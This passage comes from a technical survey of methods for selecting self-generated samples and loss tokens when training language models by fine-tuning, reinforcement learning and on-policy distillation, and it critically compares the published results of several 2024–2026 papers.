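Dropping prompts by their success rate is a cruder correction. Chauhan and colleagues kept only tasks that the model solved one to seven times out of eight, which removes both the tasks it has mastered and those it never solves. They had taught their model a second misreading, counting "the k-th smallest" from zero, and the model followed it on nearly every attempt. In one run, the answer key was correct for 395 of 428 such tasks in the first round, but the filter kept only one task. After six rounds, the model still gave the misread answer 96% of the time. Filtered fine-tuning scored 66.9% when Chaudhry restricted the mixed set to the 73 problems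 that the untrained model solved one to seven times out of eight, compared with 69.6% on the full set.

### Choosing what to accept

Many questions come without tests or known answers, so developers have tried other signs of quality. Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Importance Weighting Can Help Large Language Models Self-Improve*, compared several of them on Llama 3 8B, a model that is now well behind current ones. The model wrote 15 answers to each question, and a majority vote chose which answer to treat as correct. The other filters then removed a further 20% of the samples. The averages cover six benchmarks in arithmetic, logical inference and common sense:

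| Criterion | What it needs | What it can wrongly accept | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 22.1 |
| Tests or answer key | Tests or known answers | Lucky answers and anything the tests miss | Not compared |
| Majority vote | Several answers per question | Mistakes that most answers share | 34.0 |
| Vote and answer entropy | The same answers | Consistent mistakes | 35.2 |
| Vote and self-grading | The model's opinion of each sample | Mistakes the model can't recognise | 38.7 |
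| Vote and reward model | A separately trained scoring model | Text that the scoring model overrates | 40.4 |
| Vote and IWSI score | A few human-written solutions | Bad text with an ordinary loss | 40.4 |
| Vote, with the IWSI score as a weight | A few human-written solutions | The same, and it discards nothing | 34.2 |

A majority vote works if wrong answers are scattered. If a model is right 40% of the time and no wrong answer gets more than 10%, the correct answer wins. But if 45% of the model's answers repeat the same mistake, the vote discards the correct answers and keeps the ones with that mistake.

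Answer entropy measures how scattered the final answers are and is separate from token entropy. If 12 of 15 answers agree and the other three all differ, the entropy is 0.72 out of a maximum of 2.71. The filter discards the questions with the most scattered answers. It can't detect a mistake that all 15 answers share, because the entropy is then zero.

#### The IWSI score

Jiang and colleagues' own method, importance weighting-based self-improvement or IWSI, starts from the idea that weighted training data should have the same average loss as data from use. Their substitute for data from use is a small validation set of human-written solutions, at most 5% of the size of the training set. They apply the equation to one sample at a time, which gives

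$$w'_i=\frac{\text{average loss on the validation set}}{\text{loss on sample } i}, \qquad \text{score}_i=\max\!\left(w'_i,\frac{1}{w'_i}\right),$$

and discard the 20% of samples with the highest scores.

$w'$ compares a sample's loss with the validation set's average loss under the same model, so it isn't a density ratio, despite its name. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, that average was about 2.08. A sample with a loss of 1.04 has a ratio of 2, and one with a loss of 4.16 has a ratio of 0.5, so both have a score of 2. IWSI therefore discards text that is unusually easy or unusually hard for the model to predict. If losses are averages over tokens, two 100-token samples with losses of 1.04 and 2.08 differ in probability by a factor of $e^{104}$, but their values of $w'$ differ only by a factor of 2. Text with a loss equal to the validation average would get the best possible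 score even if it were nonsense.

This may explain why the score worked as a filter but barely worked as a weight. When used as a weight, $w'$ doubles the easy sample's influence and halves the hard one's, and multiplying it by a sample's initial loss gives the same number for every sample. This weighting does not make the training data resemble the human solutions. Jiang and colleagues also attribute the weighted version's poor results to the crude estimate.

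The score works as a filter as long as bad samples fall at its extremes. The researchers found repetitive text, missing steps and reasoning that was right by coincidence in correct GSM8K answers with very high scores. Repetition usually lowers a model's loss and a missing step may raise it, which would explain why removing both extremes helps. The share of correct answers also tended to fall as the score rose, so part of the benefit may come from removing wrong answers that had won the vote.

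IWSI beat the plain majority vote on all six benchmarks, but two arithmetic benchmarks account for about 70% of the total gain. It tied with self-grading on one benchmark and lost to it on another. It also tied with the reward model on the overall average, but this is weak evidence about today's reward models because the one tested was small and general-purpose.

The choice of validation examples mattered little. Six sets of 50 or 100 examples gave accuracies between 36.5% and 37.0% on GSM8K. Jiang and colleagues explain this by the small uncertainty in the average loss, but they calculate it by dividing the standard deviation of the losses by the number of examples instead of the square root of that number. For 100 examples, the correct uncertainty is about 0.04, not 0.004, but 0.04 is still only 2% of the average.

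#### Scoring the reasoning itself

More recent methods filter on the reasoning more directly. *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* (2025) uses the model's confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. With Llama 3.1 8B and problems whose correct answers were known, preferring high-confidence reasoning among the correct solutions improved the accuracy of both the answers and the reasoning. Selecting on answers alone left the reasoning much less accurate than the answers. But confidence is a risky criterion if it doesn't match the model's accuracy, and *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR-style training often makes that match worse.

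In *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0*, a separate model first rejects reasoning that is incoherent, repetitive or not based on the image. The filter then favours queries whose remaining solutions agree on the answer. Agreement helps to screen out lucky guesses, since several guesses rarely coincide. But a flawed method can give the same answer every time, so the filter depends on the separate model to catch flawed reasoning.

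## Selecting tokens by entropy and by divergence from a reference

Filtering whole samples gives every token in an accepted answer the same weight. In a long mathematical solution, most tokens finish a word, copy a symbol or carry out a step that the preceding text determines, and only a minority affect where the solution goes next. Token selection keeps the whole answer as input but includes only some positions in the loss. A mistake at an excluded position therefore stays in the state for every later token, as the student's turns did in Lauffer and colleagues' mixed trajectories.

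### Whose entropy

A model's entropy is high at positions in a text where it has several plausible next tokens. "Entropy" can mean that of the student, which is the model in training, or that of the teacher, which supplies the targets. It can also mean the entropy of the teacher in self-distillation, where one model plays both roles but only the teacher copy has the correct solution in its prompt. That teacher's entropy is high where even the solution leaves the next token open, as in the choice between "so" and "therefore".

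Suppose there are only four possible tokens. A student with probabilities (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) has an entropy of 0.17 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. With (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) the entropy is 1.28, close to the maximum of 1.39. A rule that keeps the most uncertain positions therefore ranks the first one last. But suppose the teacher puts 0.97 on a different token. The reverse KL divergence is then

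$$0.97\ln\frac{0.97}{0.01}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.97}\approx 4.39,$$

and the position that ranked last is the one where the two models disagree most:

| Student | Teacher | Student's entropy | Teacher's entropy | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | The same | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |
| (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 4.39 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | The same | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0 |
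| (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 1.28 | 0.94 | 0.24 |

Neither model's entropy can separate the solved position in the first row from the confident disagreement in the second.

### Training only where the policy is uncertain

Reinforcement learning often has no teacher, so the policy's own entropy is the obvious criterion for selecting tokens. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured this entropy for more than a million tokens of Qwen3-8B's reasoning about competition problems. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and 20% were above 0.67. The tokens with the highest entropy were words such as "however", "suppose" and "because", which often begin a new step. Those with the lowest were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas.

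They then trained three Qwen3 base models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and dropped the loss on all but the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | All tokens | Top 20% | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | 4,022 → 5,508 tokens |
| 14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | 4,752 → 7,628 tokens |
| 32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | 5,849 → 7,227 tokens |

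Training the 8B model on the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results than either. That model did about equally well whether the selected share was 10%, 20% or 50%. The larger models did slightly worse with 10% and clearly worse with all tokens.

The mathematics of the policy gradient explains why dropping so many tokens costs so little. GRPO and DAPO give every token in an answer the same advantage, so the size of each token's update depends on the gradient of its log probability. With respect to the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities, the expected squared length of that gradient is

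$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[\|\nabla\log p(a)\|^2\big]=1-\sum_a p(a)^2.$$

This is 0.06 for the confident student in the table and 0.70 for the uncertain one. Half of all tokens have an entropy far below 0.17, so including them in the loss barely changes the policy on average.

That doesn't explain why the larger models improved. Wang and colleagues suggest that low-entropy tokens limit exploration, because the policy's overall entropy stayed highest when they kept about 20% of tokens. The trained models also wrote answers that were 24% to 61% longer, and the extra reasoning may account for part of the gain. There is little evidence from outside the Qwen family. Llama 3.1 8B could learn from the problems only after fine-tuning on a Qwen model's answers, and although the version trained on high-entropy tokens again did better, both versions scored poorly on AIME'24.

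### Finding confident mistakes

In on-policy distillation, a teacher scores the student's own text, so researchers can measure the student's disagreement with the teacher as well as its uncertainty. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *TIP*, sorted token positions by both. In their experiments, the student was confident and agreed with the teacher at 40% to 47% of positions, was uncertain at 40% to 52%, and was confident but disagreed with the teacher at only 3% to 15%.

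To keep both the uncertain positions and the confident disagreements, they rescale the student's entropy and the reverse KL divergence to between 0 and 1 within each batch, and combine the results $\hat h$ and $\hat\delta$ as

$$s=1-(1-\hat h)(1-\hat\delta).$$

The solved position in the four-row example gets a score of 0 and the other three get 1. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, was as follows, with the teacher's size before the student's:

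| Tokens in the loss | Qwen3, 8B to 4B | Llama 3, 70B to 8B | Qwen2.5, 14B to 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.7 | 71.0 | 55.1 |
| 50%, by entropy | 78.6 | 74.0 | 54.9 |
| 20%, by entropy | 74.1 | 73.6 | 54.0 |
| 50%, by combined score | 79.1 | 74.7 | 56.2 |
| 20%, by combined score | 77.6 | 74.2 | 55.8 |
| 10%, confident disagreements only | 76.1 | 70.4 | 54.1 |

Keeping half the tokens also cut peak memory for the Qwen3 pair from 72 to 38 gigabytes. The combined score did better than entropy in every column, but some of the difference could come from how tokens were selected rather than from the score itself. The entropy version drew tokens at random, with probabilities proportional to their entropy, while the combined version always took the highest scores.

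The last row is the most surprising, because training on a tenth of the tokens gave almost the same accuracy as training on the full set, even though an entropy rule would discard nearly all of that tenth. Selecting tokens by divergence alone worked less well. When Xu and colleagues kept the 10% of tokens with the highest divergence, the Qwen3 student scored 74.3.

Their explanation is that confident disagreements produce large gradients. That is true of forward KL, whose gradient with respect to the student's logits is the student's probabilities $p$ minus the teacher's probabilities $q$. But they train with reverse KL, whose gradient for token $j$ is

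$$p_j\left(\log\frac{p_j}{q_j}-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right).$$

In the second row of the four-row table, the forward KL gradient has a length of 1.36 and the reverse KL gradient only 0.21. The reverse KL gradient is twice as long in the fourth row, at 0.42, even though the divergence there is 18 times smaller. As a student approaches certainty about a wrong token, the reverse KL loss almost stops correcting it. Selection may therefore also help because it lets the student train on confident mistakes separately, whereas in a full batch thousands of other updates outweigh their weak corrections.

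Confident disagreements mattered more in a travel-planning task. With a 14B teacher, a 1.7-billion-parameter student satisfied 12.6% of travellers' personal requirements when it trained on the 20% of tokens chosen for confident disagreement, and 11.7% when it trained on every token. With a 32B teacher, the figures were 13.6% and 12.8%. Xu and colleagues suggest that one confident error, such as booking a closed venue, can spoil a whole plan.

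A large divergence doesn't show that the student made its mistake at that position. In one example, the student adds 16, 72, 72, 36 and 4 and writes 190. It gives the final 0 a probability of 91%, while the teacher gives 60% to a 6. The correct sum is 200, so the student had already gone wrong when it wrote "19". The teacher's 6 would make 196, the sum without the final 4, so it would at best partly fix the error. In another example, the student repeats the variable $k$ where the teacher's first choice is to substitute 2. The forward KL divergence there is 5.27, even though the teacher gives $k$ a probability of 30%.

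Xiao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Evidence*, try to separate mistakes in the reasoning from differences in style. Their method, DEAR, has four steps:

1. Keep the 20% of positions where the student's entropy is highest, and call them decisions.
2. Take the student's final-layer vector at every other position, and find its highest cosine similarity to the vector at any decision.
3. Rescale that similarity and the teacher–student divergence to between 0 and 1, and multiply the similarity by one plus the divergence.
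4. Keep the top 20% of these remaining positions as "evidence" for the decisions.

The two selections together cover 36% of the tokens. The idea is that an intermediate result belongs to the same line of reasoning as the decision that led to it, while a stylistic difference does not. The averages over six mathematics benchmarks were:

| Student and teacher | All tokens | Decisions only | DEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
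| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-14B | 18.3 | 18.8 | 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen3-4B | 21.1 | 20.0 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B | 47.4 | 48.2 | 49.1 |

On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, distillation on all tokens lowered the first student's score from 53.4% to 51.3%, while DEAR raised it to 57.1%.

These results support adding low-entropy tokens to the high-entropy ones, but the case for cosine similarity is weaker. Choosing the additional tokens by divergence alone gave an average of 19.4 for the first pair, against 20.1 with the full score. About two thirds of that gap comes from AIME'24, where the full method got 11 of 240 answers right and the divergence-only version got 4. Similar final-layer vectors may also just mean that similar tokens come next, since a model computes its next-token probabilities directly from that vector.

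### When the teacher is uncertain

Another weakness of reverse KL is that it stays fairly small when the student neglects one of several acceptable tokens. If the teacher splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the student puts 0.99 on one of them, reverse KL is 0.64. It rises only to 0.69 if the student ignores the second token completely. Forward KL is 1.61 in the first case and infinite in the second.

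Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, measured the consequence. In answers by their teacher, Qwen3-8B, 18.5% of tokens had an entropy of at least 1 nat. For a 1.7B student after ordinary on-policy distillation, the share was 6.8%. Their method, EOPD, keeps every token but adds forward KL where the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8, which is about 15% to 20% of positions:

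$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)+\mathbb{1}\big[H(\pi_T)>0.8\big]\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

To save memory, the implementation estimates the first term from the sampled token and computes the second over the teacher's 16 likeliest tokens.

Compared with ordinary on-policy distillation, EOPD raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.2 points for a 0.6B student, 1.0 for a 1.7B student and 1.8 for a 4B student. The share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts rose by 1.4, 2.4 and 5.1 points, respectively. This second measure improved more than average accuracy, mainly for the two larger students, which fits the aim of keeping several ways of solving a problem. However, the benchmarks are small, and the 4B student's ten-point gain on AIME'24 amounts to three problems out of 30.

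Accuracy seemed to depend on where forward KL was added. On AMC 2023, another competition set, the 1.7B student scored 41.9% with EOPD, 39.4% with forward KL at every position and 36.9% with forward KL at a random 20% of positions. An entropy bonus, which rewards the student for being uncertain at any position, kept the student's entropy about as high as EOPD did but gave lower accuracy, because the student's alternatives matched the teacher's less well.

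Ke, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Respecting Self-Uncertainty in On-Policy Self-Distillation for Efficient LLM Reasoning*, draw the opposite conclusion from a teacher's uncertainty. Their method, EGRSD, uses a frozen copy of the student, with the reference solution in its prompt, as the teacher. The advantage at each token is

$$\hat A_t=A\,w_t\,\omega_t, \qquad \omega_t=\max\!\left(0.1,\;1-\gamma\frac{H_t}{H_{\max}}\right).$$

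$A$ is the advantage of the whole answer, based on its reward. The factor $w_t$ adjusts the size of the update by up to 20%, depending on how much seeing the solution raises or lowers the teacher's probability for the token. $H_t$ is the teacher's entropy and $H_{\max}$ is its highest value in the batch. With the paper's usual setting, $\gamma=0.3$, the most uncertain positions keep 70% of their weight, so the floor of 0.1 never applies.

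A variant replaces $H_t$ with the lowest entropy over position $t$ and the next five. A word like "alternatively" may be hard to predict, but the text after it often becomes predictable immediately, so the variant restores most of the word's weight. About 21% of tokens were temporarily uncertain in this way, and only 2% belonged to longer uncertain stretches.

After 100 training steps, the average scores on six benchmarks were:

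| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 67.3 |
| GRPO | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Self-distillation with equal weights | 66.6 | 67.5 |
| EGRSD | 67.2 | 68.2 |
| EGRSD with lookahead | 67.1 | 69.3 |

A separate test provides little evidence that the entropy weights help. Ke and colleagues trained the 8B model with nine values of $\gamma$ and evaluated each at four points in training. The average over the four points was 67.4 without entropy weighting and between 67.2 and 67.5 with it. The 68.2 in the table is the best of the four results for $\gamma=0.3$. The extra gain from lookahead comes entirely from one benchmark, HMMT 2025, and disappears when the window is three or seven tokens instead of five.

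By contrast, Xu and colleagues dismiss the teacher's entropy as a criterion because it hardly varies. For their Qwen3 teacher, it averaged 0.031, but the standard deviation was 0.055, so some positions must have had values much higher than the average. They define the student's entropy as a fraction of its maximum. If the teacher's figures use the same scale, 0.031 corresponds to about 0.37 nats for a vocabulary the size of Qwen3's, which is easier to reconcile with what Jin and colleagues found. Xu and colleagues' teacher had also been trained with reinforcement learning, which may have made it more certain.

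### Filtering trajectories before weighting tokens

A teacher's probabilities can also show that an entire answer is a poor basis for guidance. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Filter, Then Reweight*, average the teacher's log probability over all the tokens in each of the student's answers:

$$s(y)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Their method, FiRe-OPD, drops the 20% of answers with the lowest scores in each batch. In the remaining answers, every token stays in the loss with the weight

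$$\left(2-\frac{H_T}{\max H_T}\right)\left(1+\frac{H_S}{\max H_S}\right),$$

where $H_T$ is the teacher's entropy and $H_S$ the student's. The weight is highest where the teacher is certain and the student is not.

The filter removes answers with low teacher probability throughout, including correct ones in an unfamiliar style. A few confident mistakes aren't enough to remove an answer, since ten tokens with a teacher probability of 0.01 lower the average of a 1,000-token answer by less than 0.05. Filtering also moves the training states from those the student reaches by itself towards those the teacher would reach, which brings back some of the mismatch that on-policy data was meant to remove.

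With a 30B teacher and a 4B student from the Qwen3 family, the averages over eight mathematics benchmarks were:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| On-policy distillation, all tokens equal | 58.7 |
| EOPD | 58.6 |
| TIP | 59.9 |
| FiRe-OPD's token weights only | 59.0 |
| FiRe-OPD's filter only | 59.3 |
| FiRe-OPD | 60.8 |

This comparison is useful because all of the methods had the same data and computing budget, although Li, Zheng and colleagues wrote their own versions of EOPD and TIP. The token weights had little effect by themselves. In the four-position example, they would be 2.1, 2.1, 2.0 and 2.5, so they hardly favour any position. The first two positions get the same weight, as they would under any rule based on entropy alone. It is unclear why the filter and the weights add 2.1 points together but only 0.6 and 0.3 separately. Chance is a possible reason, since the largest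 gain, 6.3 points on AIME'24, is 15 more correct answers out of 240.

The paper's headline gain of 18.8 points on the Minerva benchmark, from an experiment with two teachers, probably comes from an error in a table. The reported scores are 48.5% for ordinary distillation and 67.3% for FiRe-OPD. In the paper's other experiments, models of this kind score around 45% on Minerva and 70% on OlympiadBench, except in one table where the trained students' results for the two benchmarks appear to be swapped. The 67.3% therefore looks like an OlympiadBench score. The average gain on the other four mathematics benchmarks in the two-teacher experiment was 1.4 points.

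### Keeping text close to what the model would write

Another criterion is how likely the training text already is under the model itself. It is usually used to protect old abilities, since forgetting tends to increase as a model moves away from its starting point. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) test this on written solutions to programming and mathematics problems. Before training, they run the starting model over the solutions once and mask every token with a perplexity above 2.5. A token's perplexity is one divided by its probability, so this masks the tokens to which the model gave a probability below 0.4.

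They compared this with training on the full solutions, on the model's own correct answers, and on solutions that the model had rephrased. The figures are relative changes in score:

| Training text | Llama 3 8B, trained on MATH | Its other tasks | Gemma 2 2B, trained on MBPP | Its other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written solutions | −17.8% | −14.1% | −21.8% | −38.2% |
| Own correct answers | +9.6% | +0.3% | +5.7% | −8.1% |
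| Rephrased solutions | +4.8% | −1.1% | −4.7% | −3.2% |
| Written solutions, masked | +6.4% | −0.3% | 0.0% | +0.4% |

Masking prevented nearly all the forgetting, and preparing the masks took less than ten minutes. Collecting the model's own answers took from 12 hours to more than two days, because the model wrote 32 answers to each problem. All these runs used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters and itself limits forgetting.

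The Gemma result also shows a drawback of masking, since the model kept its other abilities but gained nothing on the task it was training for. With the usual loss, the gradient on the correct token's logit has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability, so it is 0.03 for a token with probability 0.97 and 0.99 for one with probability 0.01. The mask removes the tokens with gradients above 0.6, and with them most of what the model could learn from the text. Wu and colleagues attribute the preserved abilities to smaller changes in the model's weights.

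Masking by perplexity also changes $p(y\mid x)$, because perplexity depends on the label as well as the state. Entropy and the full KL divergence depend only on the state, so selecting by them changes how much each state counts, as an importance weight would. Suppose the written solutions continue from some state with four different tokens, in the proportions 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the model already predicts those proportions, so it has nothing left to learn there. The last three tokens have perplexities of 3.3, 5 and 10, so the mask removes them. It keeps only the first, whose perplexity of 2.5 is exactly at the limit. Training then pushes the first token's probability towards 1, even though the solutions varied. DEAR has a milder version of this problem, because it measures divergence on the sampled token alone.

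In *Robust Reasoning via Dynamic Token Selection for Distribution-Aligned Self-Distillation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) object to perplexity masking because some improbable tokens are corrections the model needs. Their method, DASD, changes the text as it is generated. A copy of the model with the correct answer in its prompt proposes its six most likely next tokens. DASD checks them from most to least likely and takes the first to which the original model gives a probability above 0.2. If none qualifies, it takes the copy's first choice. Only solutions that reach the correct answer go into the training set.

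Suppose the copy gives slightly more probability to "whenever the denominator is 0", a phrase from the reference solution, where the original model would write "we set each factor equal to zero". DASD uses the original model's wording, which doesn't affect the mathematics. With Llama 3.2 3B, DASD reached 41.6% on MATH, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a 16% improvement over the untrained model and an 8% improvement over ordinary self-distillation. On MBPP, it raised the scores of all three models they tested, while ordinary self-distillation had lowered them.

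But the fallback won't necessarily preserve a correction. In the second row of the four-position table, the original model gives the wrong token a probability of 0.97 and the right one 0.01. The copy proposes the right token first, but DASD rejects it because 0.01 is below the threshold. DASD then goes down the list until it reaches the wrong token, which it accepts. The fallback operates only if the original model's most probable token isn't among the six candidates, or if the original model gives no candidate more than 0.2. Even on the hardest problems, the original model's most probable token was among the copy's top three 97.8% of the time. Confident mistakes will therefore often survive token selection, and the final check on the answer has to catch them.

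### The effect of the loss and the effect of sampling

When a distilled student becomes too certain, the cause could be on-policy data, since a model's own text contains few surprises, or it could be the divergence used in training. Most comparisons change both at once, from forward KL on the teacher's text to reverse KL on the student's own. *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) studies the two choices separately.

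Forward KL has a predictable effect. Suppose training has converged, and imagine multiplying all the student's logits by a number very close to 1. The loss can't improve to first order, and for a model that turns logits into probabilities in the standard way this implies

$$\bar H(\pi_\theta)=\bar H(\pi_T)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big],$$

where $\bar H$ is the average entropy over the training text. If the teacher averages 0.5 nats and a divergence of 0.2 remains, the student averages 0.7. On average, a converged student is never more certain than its teacher, whoever wrote the text.

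Reverse KL does not guarantee this. It usually makes the student more certain than the teacher, though in a toy model it made the student less certain once the teacher became too hard to imitate. In experiments with language models, Zucchet and Linderman found that the choice of divergence affected the student's entropy more than the source of the text did. They attribute the low entropy after on-policy distillation to reverse KL rather than to on-policy sampling. That supports Jin and colleagues' decision to keep the student's own text and change the loss. If a student can match its teacher and starts close to it, the choice of divergence makes almost no difference.

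In supervised fine-tuning, the same identity implies that the model's average entropy on the training text ends up equal to its average loss. Masking surprising tokens lowers the average loss on the remaining tokens, so it also lowers the entropy the model converges to at those positions. In self-distillation, the teacher is more certain because its prompt contains the solution, and the student learns to be more certain too. Zucchet and Linderman found that the best divergence settings for self-distillation were those that compensated for this added certainty.

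As reverse KL training lowers the student's entropy, a fixed entropy threshold would keep fewer and fewer tokens, while a rule that keeps the top 20% would keep the same share even if the student has become nearly certain everywhere. It therefore helps to log the student's average entropy alongside the share of tokens in the loss.

### Choosing a criterion

The best-supported choice depends on what the training is for:

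| Aim | Criterion | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Better reasoning through reinforcement learning | The 20% of tokens with the highest policy entropy | Longer answers, and little gain for small models |
| Distillation with less memory | Half the tokens, by the student's entropy | Confident mistakes that stay uncorrected |
| Correcting confident mistakes | The student's entropy combined with divergence from the teacher | Differences of style, and mistakes that began earlier |
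| Keeping several ways to solve a problem | Extra forward KL where the teacher is uncertain | Small gains in average accuracy |
| Fine-tuning on someone else's text without forgetting | Masking tokens the model finds improbable | No progress on the new task |

The methods differ most in how they treat uncertain tokens. Wang and colleagues train almost only on these tokens, while perplexity masking removes many of the labels at the same positions. Part of this conflict is explained by how much information each training signal provides about the alternatives. A written solution contains one token at each position, so if four tokens would be acceptable, training on it penalises the other three. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries different tokens in different attempts, and the rewards show which ones tend to lead to correct answers. A teacher's probabilities cover all the alternatives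 at once. Uncertain positions are therefore more useful for training with rewards or a teacher than with a single written solution.

The disagreement about positions where the teacher is uncertain is harder to resolve. EOPD adds a forward KL term to the loss at these positions, while EGRSD and FiRe-OPD reduce their weight. Ke and colleagues found that the average gap between the teacher's and student's log probabilities was about 140 times larger in the most uncertain tenth of positions than in the least uncertain tenth, which they take as a sign that the teacher's guidance is unreliable there. Xu and colleagues would count a large gap as a reason to train at a position if the student gave the token the higher probability. In Li, Zheng and colleagues' comparison, EOPD was no better than ordinary distillation, but they measured average accuracy, and EOPD's largest gains were in finding at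 least one correct answer in eight attempts. Lower weights may suit a model that gets one attempt, and forward KL may suit a model whose answers go to a verifier or into another round of reinforcement learning. A fair test would report both measures for both approaches.

Any such test should also include the same number of randomly chosen tokens. If random tokens train the student equally well, the benefit comes from using fewer tokens and not from the criterion. Xiao and colleagues summed the gaps between the two models' log probabilities and found that tokens selected by entropy accounted for 39.1% of the total, while a random selection accounted for 35.9%.

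## Assumptions that fail when the policy supplies its own labels

A policy that trains on its own fresh output has no covariate shift to correct, because its data contains exactly the states it reaches and the density ratio is 1 everywhere. But its labels can still be wrong. Suppose a car has drifted to the left edge of its lane, where the expert would always steer right, and the policy steers right only 30% of the time. In self-generated data from that state, 70% of the labels point further off the road, and reweighting the state cannot change them.

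### Learning from unfiltered output

Training on those labels without any selection has no systematic effect at all, good or bad. In any state $s$, the expected gradient of the log-likelihood over the policy's own actions is

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\sum_a\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

For the car, each "left" in the data raises the score for steering left by 0.3, and each "right" lowers it by 0.7. Left comes up 70% of the time, so the changes cancel on average.

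Now multiply each sample's gradient by a number $f(s,a)$, which could be a reward, or 1 for accepted samples and 0 for the rest. Because the average gradient is zero, what remains is a covariance:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]=\operatorname{Cov}\big(f,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big).$$

Everything the policy systematically learns from its own samples therefore comes from how $f$ differs between them.

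The result requires samples from exactly the distribution in the loss, and common practice often breaks this requirement. Many samplers use a lower temperature, which acts as a selection rule favouring actions the policy already prefers. At a temperature of 0.5, the car steers left 84% of the time, and training on those samples pushes the policy from 70% towards 84%. Another important mismatch, with a similar effect, is generating text under one prompt and training on it under another.

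Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, reach a related conclusion without assuming a particular training algorithm. Let $X$ be whatever determines which answers are correct, and $Z_t$ the model after round $t$. If the next model learns only from the current one's samples, then

$$I(X;Z_{t+1})\le I(X;Z_t),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. An outside signal $S$, such as a test suite, raises the limit to $I(X;Z_t)+I(X;S\mid Z_t)$.

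They conclude that synthetic data improves a model only when the training loop includes such a signal. The inequality doesn't imply this, because a model can become more accurate without gaining information. For example, Jiang and colleagues considerably improved their model by training it on answers chosen by majority vote, which uses only the model's own answers.

The training loss can't reveal bad labels. A policy's average loss on its own fresh samples equals its entropy, which for the car is 0.61 whichever direction is correct. To find bad labels, an engineer has to have an expert check a random selection of the accepted samples and count the mistakes. If there are many, some of the labels must come from a source other than the policy.

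### Answers the policy never writes

Weights also can't help with an answer that is missing from the data. A language model's support technically contains every possible text, since the model gives each one some positive probability, but it will almost never generate an answer whose probability is one in a billion.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Coverage Principle*, study a quantity that captures this better than support does. For an expert $\pi^*$ and a policy $\pi$, the coverage profile is

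$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi^*\|\pi)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right].$$

$\mathrm{Cov}_N$ measures how often the expert gives an answer that the policy is at least $N$ times less likely to give, so a lower value means better coverage. If the policy writes roughly $N$ answers and a verifier picks the best, the result provably falls short of the expert by at most about $\mathrm{Cov}_N$. Good coverage is also provably necessary for this kind of sampling to work.

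Coverage can rank policies differently from accuracy or KL divergence. Suppose each question has one right answer, which the expert always gives:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the right answer on 90% of questions | 50% | 20% |
| Chance on the other 10% | 0.01% | 20% |
| Average accuracy | 45% | 20% |
| KL divergence from the expert | 1.54 | 1.61 |
| $\mathrm{Cov}_{100}$ | 10% | 0% |
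| Questions solved at least once in 100 attempts | 90% | Almost 100% |

Policy A looks better by the usual measures, but filtering its answers would leave almost no examples for a tenth of the questions.

In Chen, Huang and colleagues' experiments on a graph reasoning task, the divergence kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse. For large $N$, coverage better predicted whether repeated sampling would succeed. Their theory shows that next-token prediction in ordinary pre-training can achieve good coverage even when the divergence over whole texts is very large, with no explicit dependence on text length. But this result assumes that the model can represent the distribution of the training text, and that this text contains good answers to the task. Coverage is also averaged over prompts, so a good average can hide complete failure on a rare but dangerous prompt.

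Computing the coverage profile directly requires the expert's probabilities. Without them, an engineer can sample repeatedly on held-out prompts and look at each prompt separately. If $n$ attempts all fail, the chance of success is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Five of Chaudhry's training problems had no correct answer in 192 attempts, which puts the success rate on each below about 1.6%. More sampling might produce correct answers to some of them. The others need an expert's demonstration, or a hint like the ones Zelikman and colleagues gave their model.

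### When the votes share a mistake

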